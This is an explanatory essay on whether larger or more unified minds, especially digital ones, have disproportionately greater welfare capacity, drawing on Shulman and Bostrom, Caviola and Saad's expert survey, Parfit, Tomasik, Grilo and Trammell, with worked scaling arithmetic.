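# Arguments that larger and more integrated minds have disproportionately greater welfare capacity

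## The question: does welfare capacity grow faster than a mind's size?

A mind's welfare capacity is the range between the worst and best levels of welfare it can have at a given time. Philosophers commonly accept that this range differs between kinds of mind, so that a chimpanzee can be much better or worse off than a beetle can. Some philosophers and forum writers hold that welfare capacity grows faster than a mind's size, in which case one vast mind could be worth more than all the smaller minds that the same resources would support. Others hold that it grows in proportion to size, more slowly, or not at all.

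Suppose someone has a fixed amount of computing power and wants to use it for minds whose lives will go well. They could use all of it for one enormous mind or divide it among a million small ones. The enormous mind would have more capacity for welfare than the million combined if capacity grows faster than size, and less if it grows more slowly.

A designer of digital minds (computer systems with a capacity for subjective experience) could make this choice, which nobody can make with biological brains because evolution has set their sizes. The natural measure of a digital mind's size is compute, the amount of computation it uses. People who discuss the related question of how much a bee's suffering counts compared with a human's usually measure size in neurons. Let W(n) be the welfare capacity of one mind that uses n units of compute.

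### What welfare capacity covers

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad 2025), a survey of 67 experts, defines a digital mind's welfare capacity as its capacity for benefits and harms that matter morally in themselves. Because the definition includes harms, a mind with a great capacity can suffer greatly. Two minds can also have equal capacities but different ranges of welfare. If one ranges from −90 to +10 and the other from −10 to +90, both span 100 units, but anyone who wished them well would much rather create the second. So an argument for building vast minds also needs the premise that the top of the range rises with its width.

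Capacity is also different from the welfare that a mind actually has. A vast mind that was always in a neutral state would add nothing to the world's happiness, however much joy it could feel. Capacity doesn't include what a mind might become if someone rebuilt it. Caviola and Saad point out that a digital mind could scale itself up by acquiring more graphics processors, the chips that run most AI systems, and paying for the electricity. In the notation above, this increases the mind's n but doesn't change the capacity it had at its original n.

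Moral status is a separate matter, concerning how much a given amount of welfare counts depending on whose it is. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), a draft paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguishes super-beneficiaries, which are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into their own well-being, from super-patients, which have superhuman moral status. It cites the philosopher Shelly Kagan for the view that status comes in degrees and multiplies the weight of a being's interests. Others think that humans already have full moral status and that nothing could have more.

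Multiplying capacity by status can give a quantity that grows faster than a mind's size, even when neither does so alone. If capacity rises as n to the power 0.75 and status as n to the power 0.5, where n is size, their product rises as n to the power 1.25. Large minds could therefore *matter* disproportionately even though their welfare capacity grows more slowly than their size.

Some of the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey doubted that the notion of capacity is precise enough for this kind of work. Human capacity depends on the outer limits of human happiness and suffering, and we may have no clear idea where those limits are. Using the intensity of ordinary experiences instead would require stipulating which circumstances count as ordinary. Comparing a human with a digital mind is harder still. These doubts are serious here because a ranking of minds can't show whether capacity grows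 faster than size. If we know only that A has more capacity than B, and B more than C, we can choose numbers that give any rate of growth we like. To compare growth rates, we need a common unit that lets us say, for example, that one mind's range is two thousand times another's.

### Two hypotheses about mind scale

Shulman and Bostrom imagine a scale of possible minds. It runs from minds like an insect's, or even a thermostat's, if a thermostat can have one, to superintelligent minds that do more computation than the whole present human population. Both the cost of building a mind and its moral significance rise along the scale, and the question is which rises faster.

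If welfare grows more slowly than the resources a mind requires, building vast numbers of tiny minds produces the greatest total welfare. Shulman and Bostrom add that, in that case, insects may already far exceed humanity in their combined capacity for welfare. Enormous populations of digital minds that barely qualify as minds would then take precedence over both. If welfare grows faster than the resources required, the greatest total comes from concentrating those resources in a few giant minds.

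Both recommendations rest on the total view, on which a population's value is the sum of its members' welfare. They also apply to misery. On the second hypothesis, the most resource-efficient way to produce an immense amount of suffering would be to make one giant mind suffer. Shulman and Bostrom want measures against the very efficient production of bad lives, even if those measures require some sacrifice from humans.

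Shulman and Bostrom are suspicious of the view that roughly human-sized minds have the most welfare capacity per unit of size. This would require a critical threshold or a kink in the curve near our own level, on a scale that runs from thermostats to machines larger than humanity. From an impartial standpoint, that would be quite a coincidence. They allow that it might be less of one on theories that tie the concept of well-being to human experience or human nature.

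The remark is persuasive about where a peak would be, but it gives no reason to prefer giant minds to tiny ones. It also allows for a best size somewhere in the middle of the scale, as long as nobody assumes in advance that the best size is ours.

Shulman and Bostrom also argue that even if the human brain were the ideal size, its structure would probably not be ideal. Much of the cortex processes high-resolution visual information, yet blind people seem just as aware as sighted people and have the same moral status. A designer who left such parts out might get the same capacity from less compute. That gain would come from better design, not from a change in size. To isolate the effect of size, W(n) has to be defined over minds of equally good design.

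### The arithmetic of a fixed budget

A fixed budget of C units of compute can run C/n minds that use n units each. If each mind has welfare capacity W(n), the total capacity is (C/n) × W(n), or C × W(n)/n. Since C is fixed, the total depends only on W(n)/n, the capacity per unit of compute.

If W(n) is the welfare capacity of a mind of size n, growth is *superlinear* when W(n)/n rises with n, so that larger minds have more capacity per unit of size, and *sublinear* when W(n)/n falls. If W(n)/n is constant, capacity is proportional to size, and dividing the same total size among more or fewer minds doesn't change the total capacity.

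A convenient way to model welfare capacity is W(n) = k × n^a, where n is the mind's size, k is a constant and a is the scaling exponent. Capacity grows superlinearly with size if a is above 1 and sublinearly if a is below 1. The example here uses a budget of 1,000,000 units and sets k at 1, so a mind of size 1 has a capacity of 1.

| Size of each mind | Number of minds | Total capacity, exponent 0.5 | Total capacity, exponent 1 | Total capacity, exponent 1.5 |
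|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 32,000 | 1 million | about 32 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |

For example, at an exponent of 1.5, a mind of size 1,000 has a capacity of about 31,600, so a thousand such minds have a total capacity of about 32 million. Going from the smallest minds to the largest multiplies the total capacity by a thousand at an exponent of 1.5 and divides it by a thousand at 0.5.

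Exponents nearer to 1 have milder effects. At 1.1, the single giant mind has a capacity of about 4 million, only four times that of the million small minds combined. An advantage of that size can easily disappear if the giant mind uses a smaller share of its capacity than the small minds do. Suppose the giant mind reaches a tenth of its capacity and the small minds reach half of theirs. The giant then has about 400,000 units of welfare and the small minds have 500,000 in total. With an exponent of 1.5, the giant would still be far ahead, at 100 million. These calculations also leave out the resources needed to move signals around a very large machine, and they treat the exponent as known, when anyone making the choice would be unsure of it.

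All three rows of the table use the same compute, but they differ in the number of minds and, except at an exponent of 1, in how much welfare is possible. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) warns that these quantities can diverge, and mainly estimates the number of minds. Even that number can be hard to determine. In one of Shiller's examples, a single AI model on a single cluster of chips provides the conversation for a hundred different virtual friends. If welfare capacity grows in proportion to size, we don't need to decide whether this is one mind of size 100 or a hundred minds of size 1, because the total capacity is 100 either way. But one mind of size 100 has a capacity of 1,000 with an exponent of 1.5 and 10 with an exponent of 0.5, while a hundred minds of size 1 still have a total capacity of 100.

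The exponent matters just as much in the debate about animals. In *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*, Grilo (2025) assumed that an animal's welfare range is its neuron count, as a fraction of the human count, raised to an exponent between 0 and 2. At an exponent of 0.5, Grilo's best guess, an animal needs a hundred times as many neurons to have ten times the range, but at 2 it needs only a little over three times as many. Grilo then multiplied by population and by a guess at how well each kind of animal lives. Soil animals such as ants, mites and nematodes account for the largest total for every exponent up to 1.24, and humans overtake them at 1.25. Grilo guessed that the soil animals' total is one of suffering.

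The switch comes at an exponent above 1 because the two sides have unequal resources. By Grilo's figures, soil animals have about 253 times as many neurons in total as humans, so they are still well ahead at an exponent of 1. With a fixed budget, both sides have the same resources and the switch comes at exactly 1.

### Growth from a fixed overhead

A fixed overhead is enough to make growth superlinear. Suppose the machinery a mind needs before it can feel anything takes T units of compute, and each unit beyond T adds one unit of capacity. Then W(n) = n − T for any n above T, and W(n) is zero below it. Above T, capacity per unit of compute is 1 − T/n, which rises with n, so growth is superlinear by the definition.

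Let T be 100 and the budget again 1,000,000. Minds of size 200 spend half their compute on overhead, so their total capacity is 500,000. Minds of size 1,000 have a total capacity of 900,000, and a single mind of size 1,000,000 has a capacity of 999,900. This last thousandfold increase in size raises the total by about 11 per cent, whereas an exponent of 1.5 would have multiplied it by about 32. The gain comes entirely from incurring the overhead once instead of a thousand times, since nothing in the larger mind works better than in the smaller ones.

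An overhead of this sort can look like a steep power law in a narrow sample. A mind of size 150 has a capacity of 50, and one of size 200 has a capacity of 100, twice as much for a third more compute. Someone who fitted a power law to those two minds would get an exponent of about 2.4 and would greatly overestimate the capacity of a mind of size 1,000,000. Similarly, the idea that a single neuron feels nothing while billions together feel a great deal supports some kind of threshold. Even Grilo, who applies a smooth power law all the way down to nematodes with about 240 neurons, would not be surprised if welfare fell much faster below some number of neurons. But such a drop would not be evidence that capacity grows faster than size among large minds.

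If returns diminish above the threshold, the best size is quite small. For example, if capacity is the square root of n − T instead of n − T itself, capacity per unit of compute is highest when n is exactly twice T. With T at 100, the budget gives a total capacity of 50,000 when divided into minds of size 200, 30,000 when divided into minds of size 1,000, and about 1,000 when used for the single giant. The overhead determines where this peak falls, so its position in the middle of the scale is not a coincidence. Whether the peak is near human size depends on how much overhead a mind needs before it has any capacity.

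Tomasik's *Is brain size morally relevant* gives a more extreme version. One of its examples is the branch predictor, a small circuit that guesses which instructions a processor will need next. We could describe it as a very simple agent for which a wrong guess is the worst possible outcome, but hardly anyone would give its wrong guesses as much weight as a zebra's violent death. One response is to set a minimum level of complexity and count every mind above it equally. Tomasik finds a continuous weighting more attractive, because a minimum creates absurd cases at the boundary. Under a minimum, someone with a fixed budget would do best to create as many minds as possible that only just clear it.

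### More capacity, and more capacity per unit of size

If a bigger mind has more welfare capacity, W(n) rises with n. The claim that it has more capacity per unit of size is much stronger. It means that W(n)/n rises with n, and only this claim favours putting the budget into a few vast minds. If W(n) grows as n^0.5, for example, a bigger mind always has more capacity but is always a worse use of compute, because it has less capacity per unit of size.

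A thought experiment from Robert Wiblin, described by Tomasik, supports the claim that a larger mind has more welfare capacity, but not the claim that capacity grows faster than size. It compares a mouse with Mouse+, which has the same brain plus a lot of extra machinery. Mouse+ can do everything the mouse can do and much more, and it seems that the extra abilities should count for something. One can reject this if the extra machinery has nothing to do with feeling. But even if we accept it, and Mouse+ is a thousand times the size of the mouse, the argument only requires Mouse+ to have more capacity than one mouse, while superlinear growth would require it to have more than a thousand mice.

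A small brain can matter more per neuron than a large one and still matter much less overall. Tomasik gives several reasons why small brains might matter more per neuron. A larger share of an insect's neurons may help produce pain. Evolution has also had to make small brains efficient, whereas large ones contain a lot of repeated circuitry. Each neuron may also play a bigger part in a small brain, much as each employee does in a start-up. By the figures Tomasik uses, a human has about 105,000 times as many neurons as a bee. If, purely for illustration, human suffering counts a thousand times as much as comparable bee suffering, then each human neuron matters about a hundredth as much as each bee neuron. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.6.

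Caviola and Saad's survey measured opinion on something close to the first claim. It asked experts to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how much of digital minds' total welfare ten years later would come from minds with over 1,000 times the capacity of a typical human. The median answer was 7.5 per cent and the most common answer was zero. One reason the experts gave was that welfare may grow sublinearly with cognitive or computational power. They also said that such high-capacity minds might be too hard to build within ten years, and that developers would have little commercial reason to want them.

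Caviola and Saad also call these minds super-beneficiaries, but they define the term by capacity, whereas Shulman and Bostrom define it by efficiency. A mind with 1,000 times human capacity might need a million times the compute of a digital mind with human capacity, which would make it a very inefficient use of compute. So an expert could have answered 90 per cent and still believed that welfare capacity grows sublinearly. An expert who answered zero might have doubted only that anyone would build such a mind so soon.

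The answer also depends on how size is measured. Shiller scores AI systems on five traits, such as stable goals and general intelligence, then adds up the scores and squares the sum to get a "degree of mindedness". Shiller squares the sum because the traits reinforce one another. For example, a more intelligent system can also be more of an agent. A system with a sum of 10 therefore counts as about twice as minded as one with a sum of 7. Mindedness here measures apparent traits rather than welfare, but it illustrates the difficulty. It grows superlinearly with the summed trait score, but whether it grows superlinearly with compute depends on how much more compute a system needs to get from 7 to 10. If it needs ten times as much, mindedness per unit of compute falls to about a fifth of what it was.

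## The argument from super-beneficiaries

If some beings, called super-beneficiaries, could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources, a fixed supply of resources would do more good if it went to them. Economists and philosophers discussed such beings long before anyone considered building one. But this argument favors vast minds only if larger minds get more well-being from each unit of resources, and most of the proposed ways to create a super-beneficiary have little to do with size.

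### From Edgeworth to the utility monster

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist F. Y. Edgeworth asked how to distribute wealth, labour and population to produce the greatest possible happiness. He defined one person as having a greater capacity for happiness than another if the same means give that person more pleasure, and each further increment of means also adds more. Capacity in this sense is the rate at which a person converts means into pleasure, not the range between a being's worst and best states. Edgeworth compared the distribution problem to sharing out fuel among engines of different efficiency.

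Edgeworth also assumed that each increment of means adds less pleasure than the one before. The people with the greatest capacity for pleasure therefore receive the first increments, but only until the next one would give someone else more pleasure. Suppose one person's pleasure is ten times the square root of their means, while each of a hundred others has pleasure equal to the square root of theirs. With 200 units of means to distribute, total pleasure is highest when the first person gets 100 and the others get one each. The total is then 200 units of pleasure, compared with about 141 if the first person gets everything.

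Edgeworth thought that welfare capacity rises with evolution, and concluded that people below a certain level of capacity should have no children. His conclusion rests on a postulate that compares each generation with an equal number of more capable beings. This leaves out how many less capable beings the same resources would support, and the choice between one large mind and many small ones depends on that number.

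In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a "utility monster", a being whose gains never diminish and which gains enormously more from any sacrifice by others than they lose. Utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, then seems to require sacrificing everyone to the monster. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism. He raised it while discussing animals, and added that humans might be "utility devourers" in relation to them. He did not specify there how big the monster is or explain why its gains are so large.

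Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, doubted that anyone can imagine Nozick's utility monster. If billions of people live on starvation rations so that the monster can have everything else, its life must be millions of times as good as the best life we know. The gap would have to be like the one between us and a barely conscious creature such as an oyster. Parfit thought this weakened Nozick's example, but he allowed that a utilitarian could reply that the monster would be like a god. In its presence, we might lose confidence in our right to equal treatment, much as we don't think that lower animals have a right to equality with us.

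Comparing humans with oysters makes a millionfold gap in welfare between minds seem less strange, but it is not evidence that welfare capacity grows faster than brain size. If a human brain were ten million times the size of an oyster's nervous system and a human life were a million times as good, the scaling exponent would be about 0.86, and superlinear growth requires an exponent above 1.

Parfit's number is huge because so many people give up resources to the monster. Suppose five billion people each lose one unit of welfare. The monster must gain more than five billion units, but it has five billion people's resources, so it needs only a little more than one unit from each person's share. A human couldn't keep this up through all five billion shares, because food and housing don't make a brain any bigger and their benefits soon run out. A digital mind could spend its resources on compute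 and grow. If its capacity rose in proportion to its size, and it was as well designed as a human and used the same fraction of its capacity, its gain would only equal the people's loss. To gain more than they lost, it would need either a better design or capacity that grew faster than its size.

### Nine routes

Shulman and Bostrom answer Parfit by arguing that digital minds could outdo humans in several ways at once, so their case doesn't depend on any one of them. They list nine ways digital minds could have more welfare than humans per unit of resources.

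| Route | Source of the gain | Role of a mind's size |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | Fast, exact copying | None: more minds of the same size |
| Cost of living | Cheap hardware and virtual goods | None: cheaper minds of the same size |
| Subjective speed | More experience per calendar year | Gain roughly proportional to hardware |
| Hedonic skew | More time in pleasant states | None |
| Hedonic range | More intense pleasure | None, apart from a footnote on larger minds |
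| Inexpensive preferences | Desires that are easy to satisfy | None: small minds would do |
| Preference strength | Stronger desires | Unclear |
| Objective goods and flourishing | More knowledge, achievement, friendship and virtue | Some of these goods may need larger minds |
| Mind scale | A more efficient size of mind | Direct, but it could favour large or small minds |

Copying and low living costs are the most straightforward. Software can copy itself exactly and quickly, so a population of digital minds could grow until it ran out of hardware. Each mind might also cost very little to run. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's illustrations, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month keeps ten digital minds running for a year. The same energy therefore supports 120 times as much life, and none of the ten minds has to be larger than a human mind. It is less certain that digital minds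 would be so cheap to run. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique written for Arb Research, David Mathers (2022) points out that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence for this beyond the expectation that hardware costs will fall.

More hardware can benefit an individual mind by making it run faster. Computer clocks run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023) suggests that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation. But Shulman and Bostrom cite Robin Hanson's estimate that running a mind twice as fast takes close to twice the hardware, up to speeds well above human ones, and they expect further gains to become more expensive near the limits of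 technology.

Welfare per unit of hardware therefore stays roughly level as a mind speeds up, and eventually falls, so speed doesn't bring increasing returns. It does let a digital mind avoid Edgeworth's diminishing returns until that decline begins. This is still much better than humans can do, since nobody can double their lifespan by doubling their wealth.

The two hedonic routes depend on how the mind is designed. Evolution has made human pleasure hard to sustain. People enjoy food less as their hunger fades, and boredom and tolerance dull any repeated pleasure. A designer could loosen these limits so that a mind spent more time near the top of its range, however wide that range is. Mathers worries that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it. A hedonist, who thinks that well-being consists of pleasure, could still call that life a success, but someone who thinks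 a good life needs a balance of different goods could not.

Designers might also raise the maximum intensity of pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom point out that an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within moments in a fire, whereas no meal or mating offers a comparable gain so quickly. Evolution may therefore have produced pains more intense than any pleasure. An engineered mind could have pleasures as intense as the worst human agony. This argument is based on which intensities helped animals reproduce, so if it works at all, it works for small minds too.

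Mathers doubts that maximum intensity varies between conscious minds. Intensities are hard to compare across individuals, and Mathers thinks one of the best ways to compare them implies that every mind capable of pleasure has the same peak. If that were so, and capacity were just peak intensity, W(n) would be constant and capacity per unit of size would be inversely proportional to size.

A commenter on Mathers's post replied that one could start with a digital copy of a human brain and alter it step by step, making its experiences more intense each time, but was unsure whether there would be any fact about *how much* more intense they had become. The commenter also argued that one person's worst suffering might be 20 times as intense as their greatest pleasure, and another's 40 times, in which case no rescaling could make the top, bottom and zero points of both ranges match. Mathers conceded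 that this probably defeats the simple version of the proposal.

On theories that equate well-being with getting what one wants, a designer could produce well-being easily by creating minds with very modest desires. Shulman and Bostrom's examples include a desire that at least fourteen stars exist. Some philosophers would exclude unreasonable desires, such as an obsession with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns, but virtual reality might also satisfy more ordinary desires, for love or achievement, with very few resources. If anything, the argument from modest desires favours small minds, since a mind presumably needs little machinery to have a simple desire, such as wanting a button pressed.

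Making desires *stronger* is harder. In standard decision theory, an agent's choices show only how strong its preferences are relative to one another, so multiplying all its utilities by a thousand wouldn't change its choices. One way to compare agents is to give each agent's preferences equal weight, but then a digital thermostat might count for as much as a complex mind. Shulman and Bostrom think this neglects psychological complexity and the emotional colouring of desires. If complexity strengthens preferences, larger minds might have stronger ones, but Mathers finds little argument in their paper that digital minds could have stronger preferences than humans.

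### Where size comes in

In a footnote on hedonic range, Shulman and Bostrom come closest to arguing that larger minds have greater welfare capacity. They suggest that a larger mind that was "more conscious" could contain a greater *amount* of maximally intense experience, even if pleasure can get no more intense once it captures a mind's whole attention and overrides every other concern.

This seems plausible, but the extra hardware could also run a second mind. In their later *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman tentatively hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one, other things being equal. So a mind twice the size would have to contain more than twice as much maximally intense pleasure to be a better use of the hardware than two copies of the original.

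Another argument for super-beneficiaries appeals to objective list theories, on which some things are good for us whatever we feel about them. Many of the goods on these lists have no obvious upper limit. A superintelligent machine, for example, could know far more than any human. Shulman and Bostrom also draw on an account by Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas, on which the best achievements realise challenging goals through plans with many layers of sub-plans. Digital "super-achievers" could pursue ever more elaborate projects without losing motivation. Knowledge and achievement on this scale probably require large minds, but how fast their value grows is a further question.

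Other goods on the list don't obviously need a large mind. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a digital mind that starts life with extensive moral knowledge and perfect motivation, and so never does wrong. Perfect motivation needn't require a large mind, though extensive knowledge may require some capacity. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that friendship might reduce to ingredients such as loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, which a designer could combine more efficiently. If well-being means fulfilling one's nature, a simple being might flourish completely. Mathers adds that a mind built to maximise one of these goods might have very little of the others.

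Mind scale is the only one of the nine routes explicitly about size. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether it favours giant minds or tiny ones, concluding only that super-beneficiaries could plausibly come in "different sizes". They add that many theories of consciousness specific enough to apply to computers seem to count extremely simple systems as conscious, which would help the case for tiny minds. The *Propositions* are more cautious about such theories and suggest that a significant degree of consciousness takes significant computation and complexity. This requirement would be a fixed overhead for each mind, so it would count mainly against the smallest minds.

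In the model W(n) = k × n^a, better design raises k, while a determines how capacity grows with size. Suppose a human-sized mind uses one unit of compute and a human has one unit of capacity. If a better design raises k to 100 but a is 0.5, a mind of size 1 has 100 times human capacity, which makes it a super-beneficiary. At size 10,000, the same design yields only as much capacity per unit of compute as a human, and at size 1,000,000 it yields a tenth as much. A million minds of size 1 would have a thousand times the total capacity of one mind of size 1,000,000.

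Shulman and Bostrom therefore make a good case that some digital minds could be far more efficient than humans at turning resources into welfare, but they haven't shown that this efficiency rises with size. Someone could accept eight of their nine routes and still give all the resources to small minds.

### One monster or a population

Mathers's most important objection is that Shulman and Bostrom conflate being efficient with being numerous. They define a super-beneficiary as an unusually efficient individual, yet the first route they list is that digital minds will be numerous. A large population doesn't make its members efficient, and it doesn't make the group efficient either, because a group can produce most of the world's well-being by using most of the world's resources. Mathers allows that the passage on reproduction may just be in the wrong part of the paper.

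The best reply is that a population can be a utility monster. Parfit made this point about an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, which he called "another Utility Monster". Its total happiness comes from the number of lives, so we can imagine it, unlike Nozick's monster. Shulman and Bostrom's abstract also distinguishes the collective benefits of mass-produced minds from the claims of exceptional individuals. *Digital Minds*, a later survey of research questions, treats the ease of copying separately from the ways a single digital mind might exceed the human range.

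Copying also affects efficiency. One person given a million times the usual resources soon runs out of good uses for them, but a population that copies itself can turn each new share into another life as good as the last, so its returns needn't diminish. Copying doesn't make the population more efficient than its members, but it lets the population stay as efficient as they are while it grows. If each member needs few resources, humans could face a rival with an overwhelming claim on resources, which is the conclusion Shulman and Bostrom were arguing for.

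This reply saves their argument but weakens the case for giant minds. It shows that a utility monster could consist entirely of small minds, and that a digital mind with a million times the usual resources might do just as well by making a million copies of itself as by growing.

### What experts expect

Caviola and Saad conducted their survey in February and March 2025. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important, so the doubts about super-beneficiaries are unlikely to come mainly from people who dismiss digital minds altogether.

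When asked what share of digital minds' welfare would come from those with over 1,000 times human welfare capacity, participants gave a median answer of 7.5 per cent and a mean of 23.1 per cent. The mean was higher because a minority expected these minds to contribute a great deal. Some participants thought the share would be either very small or very large, since even a few such minds could account for most of the total.

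Suppose exceptional digital minds have 1,000 times human capacity, the other digital minds have human capacity, and all digital minds do equally well relative to their capacity. If about one mind in 12,000 were exceptional, the exceptional minds would have 7.5 per cent of all welfare, which was the median answer. At one in a thousand they would have half, and at one in a hundred about 91 per cent. A small difference of opinion about how many of these minds people will build could therefore lead to very different answers.

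Participants who took the possibility seriously mentioned faster hardware, the lack of any clear upper limit on welfare, and the chance that utilitarians would deliberately create such minds. Some argued that humans may already be super-beneficiaries compared with insects, so digital minds could be super-beneficiaries compared with us. Like Parfit's oyster, this argument is not evidence that welfare capacity grows superlinearly.

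The idea that welfare grows sublinearly is the sceptics' reason that bears most directly on the scaling exponent. Extra processing might go into more sophisticated behaviour or finer distinctions between similar states, and so add less than proportionally to how good or bad a mind can feel. Caviola and Saad list this as a consideration that participants raised, but don't report how many held it.

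Caviola and Saad asked participants about individual capacity, not efficiency, so the survey can't settle whether large minds are the better use of compute. They also excluded the main alternative to giant minds, huge populations of much simpler ones, by telling participants to consider only digital minds with at least roughly human capacity. They did this to avoid disagreements about such populations. They set no rule for counting minds because they couldn't find a suitable one, so participants may have differed over whether a vast computer system would be one exceptional mind or many ordinary ones.

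## The argument from larger and more unified experience

Shulman and Bostrom suggested in a footnote that a larger mind might contain more maximally intense pleasure than a smaller one, but they didn't say what the extra pleasure would consist of. In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell offered an answer by proposing that experiences differ in size as well as intensity. If so, one mind can have a greater welfare capacity than another even if both can feel equally intensely. How much greater depends on how the parts of an experience combine. Under Trammell's preferred rule, capacity grows in proportion to experience size, so any faster growth would have to come from something else, such as the unity of a large experience.

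### How one experience can be larger than another

Trammell uses "experience" to mean everything that one subject feels at a single moment. For a human, this usually includes a field of vision, feelings of pressure all over the body and an inner monologue. Hedonic intensity is how strongly good or bad an experience feels. Trammell thinks the welfare in an experience is proportional to its hedonic intensity alone only when we compare experiences of the same size, though hedonists often assume that this is always true. He likens an experience to a population, whose total welfare depends on how many people it contains as well as on how happy they are.

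His first example is vision. When people close one eye, darkness replaces part of what they could see, but that darkness is so hard to attend to that their field of vision seems to have shrunk. Now suppose surgeons restore sight to a woman's blind eye while her good eye is open. Her field of vision expands without anything she could already see shrinking to make room. It doesn't double, because the two eyes' views overlap.

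Trammell extends this to the rest of experience. People who gain weight grow more skin but no more sensory neurons, so an ice bath should feel about as bad to them as it did before. But someone who has just lost an arm, and has no phantom sensations, seems to have a smaller field of bodily feeling. Experience size therefore depends on what the brain does rather than on body size.

Trammell next assigns hedonic intensity to parts of an experience. A patient can tell a doctor that the pain is intense in one place and mild in another. Suppose a person has an ache in each arm, and the ache in the right arm goes away. The left arm hurts as much as before, but the person feels better overall. Since the worst pain is no less intense, Trammell concludes that the person feels better because there is less pain.

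Trammell argues that even if a fruit fly could feel depressed "from head to toe", and just as intensely as a human, it might have much less experience for the depression to affect. Signs of depression in fruit flies may therefore not be enough to infer that a fly's welfare capacity is close to a human's.

### Summing and averaging

So far, the argument shows only that an experience has more welfare if one part of it feels better and no part feels worse. Many rules for combining the parts meet this condition. Trammell allows, for example, that aches in both arms might be only one and a half times as bad as an ache in one.

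The rule Trammell finds most attractive divides an experience into equal parts and adds up their hedonic intensities. (If experience is continuous, an integral replaces the sum.) If each part can range from −10 to +10, an experience with 100 parts can range from −1,000 to +1,000, and one with 200 parts from −2,000 to +2,000. Doubling experience size therefore doubles welfare capacity, a scaling exponent of exactly 1. He concludes that we should likewise be indifferent between putting two animals in an ice bath and putting in one animal of a very similar species whose experiences are twice as large.

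Trammell suspects that welfare capacity grows faster than the number of neurons, but he bases this mainly on a separate argument about taking a brain apart. The summing rule doesn't imply it, because the rule doesn't specify how much larger an experience becomes when a mind gets more compute. If ten times the compute made a mind's experience only five times as large, the exponent would be about 0.7, and if twenty times as large, about 1.3. We can't tell from Trammell's examples which is more likely. He also distinguishes a larger experience from a more detailed one. Laser surgery can sharpen someone's vision without widening it, and a bigger brain might similarly use most of its extra neurons to add detail.

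The main alternative to summing is averaging, which takes the welfare of an experience to be the mean intensity of its parts. If averaging is correct, the size of an experience does not affect welfare capacity, so a mind a thousand times as large as another would have the same welfare range.

Summing and averaging both count two aching arms as worse than one, because the pain increases while the rest of the experience stays the same size. To separate the rules, we need cases in which the experience itself grows. Suppose a mind has ten parts, each at −9, and then gains ten more, each at −5. The sum falls from −90 to −140, but the average rises from −9 to −7. Averaging therefore implies that the mind is better off after gaining ten painful parts without losing any of its original pain. This is a serious problem for averaging. A close counterpart arises in population ethics, where judging a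 population by its average welfare can favour adding people whose lives are miserable but less miserable than everyone else's.

Summing has an odd consequence too. Until the amputee's brain adjusts, a full-body ice bath is less bad for the amputee than for someone with two arms. Trammell accepts this, and it is easier to accept than the result about added pain, since the amputee has one fewer freezing limb.

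Even if summing is right, it requires a standard for when two parts of an experience are equal in size. Lee (2019), in *The Microstructure of Experience*, notes that it is unclear how size applies to experiences. Seeing a cup is in some sense a smaller experience than seeing the whole room, but arguably not in the sense in which a cup is smaller than a room. Seeing the room includes seeing the cup, so we can at least put these two experiences in order. A dog's sense of smell and a human's field of vision don't contain each other, and Trammell's account provides no unit for comparing them. Without a unit, we can at best rank experiences by size, which isn't enough to determine a scaling exponent.

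### What unity could add

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He called this the principle of organic unities. His best-known example is awareness of a beautiful object. He thought that the object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it, and that mere awareness also has little value, but that awareness of a beautiful object is very good.

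If a large experience is an organic unity, its welfare might exceed the total welfare of its parts. For example, someone listening to a song hears one chord at a time, but how good each chord sounds depends on the chords before it. Similarly, a view can be beautiful because of how its parts fit together, even if no small patch of it would be beautiful alone.

Trammell replies that such effects can still belong to the parts. The earlier chords make the present chord feel better, and the rest of the landscape makes each patch more pleasant to see. We can then add up the parts as before, using the intensities they have in that setting. Moore, by contrast, holds that a part has the same value wherever it occurs and that the extra value belongs to the whole.

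Trammell's reply preserves the summing rule, but it doesn't guarantee that welfare capacity grows in proportion to the number of parts. If every part feels better because of the others, and a larger experience has more of this mutual support, the sum will grow faster than the number of parts. So how fast the extra value grows matters more than whether it belongs to the parts or the whole. Suppose each part contributes one unit of welfare capacity and unity adds a bonus. The table compares 1,000 parts divided among ten minds with the same 1,000 parts combined in one.

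| Bonus for unity | Ten minds of 100 parts each | One mind of 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 units for every mind | 1,100 | 1,010 |
| A tenth of the number of parts | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| The number of parts squared, divided by 1,000 | 1,100 | 2,000 |

A fixed bonus favours the small minds, because each of them gets the full bonus. A bonus proportional to experience size favours neither the small minds nor the large one. Only a bonus that grows faster than experience size favours the large mind. All three bonuses are worth 10 units to a mind of 100 parts, so we could not learn which one is correct by studying only minds of that size.

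Moore's principle doesn't determine which of these bonuses is right, and it also allows a whole to be worth *less* than its parts. The musical examples don't obviously support the last row either. A string quartet can be as beautiful as a symphony, even though much more happens in the symphony.

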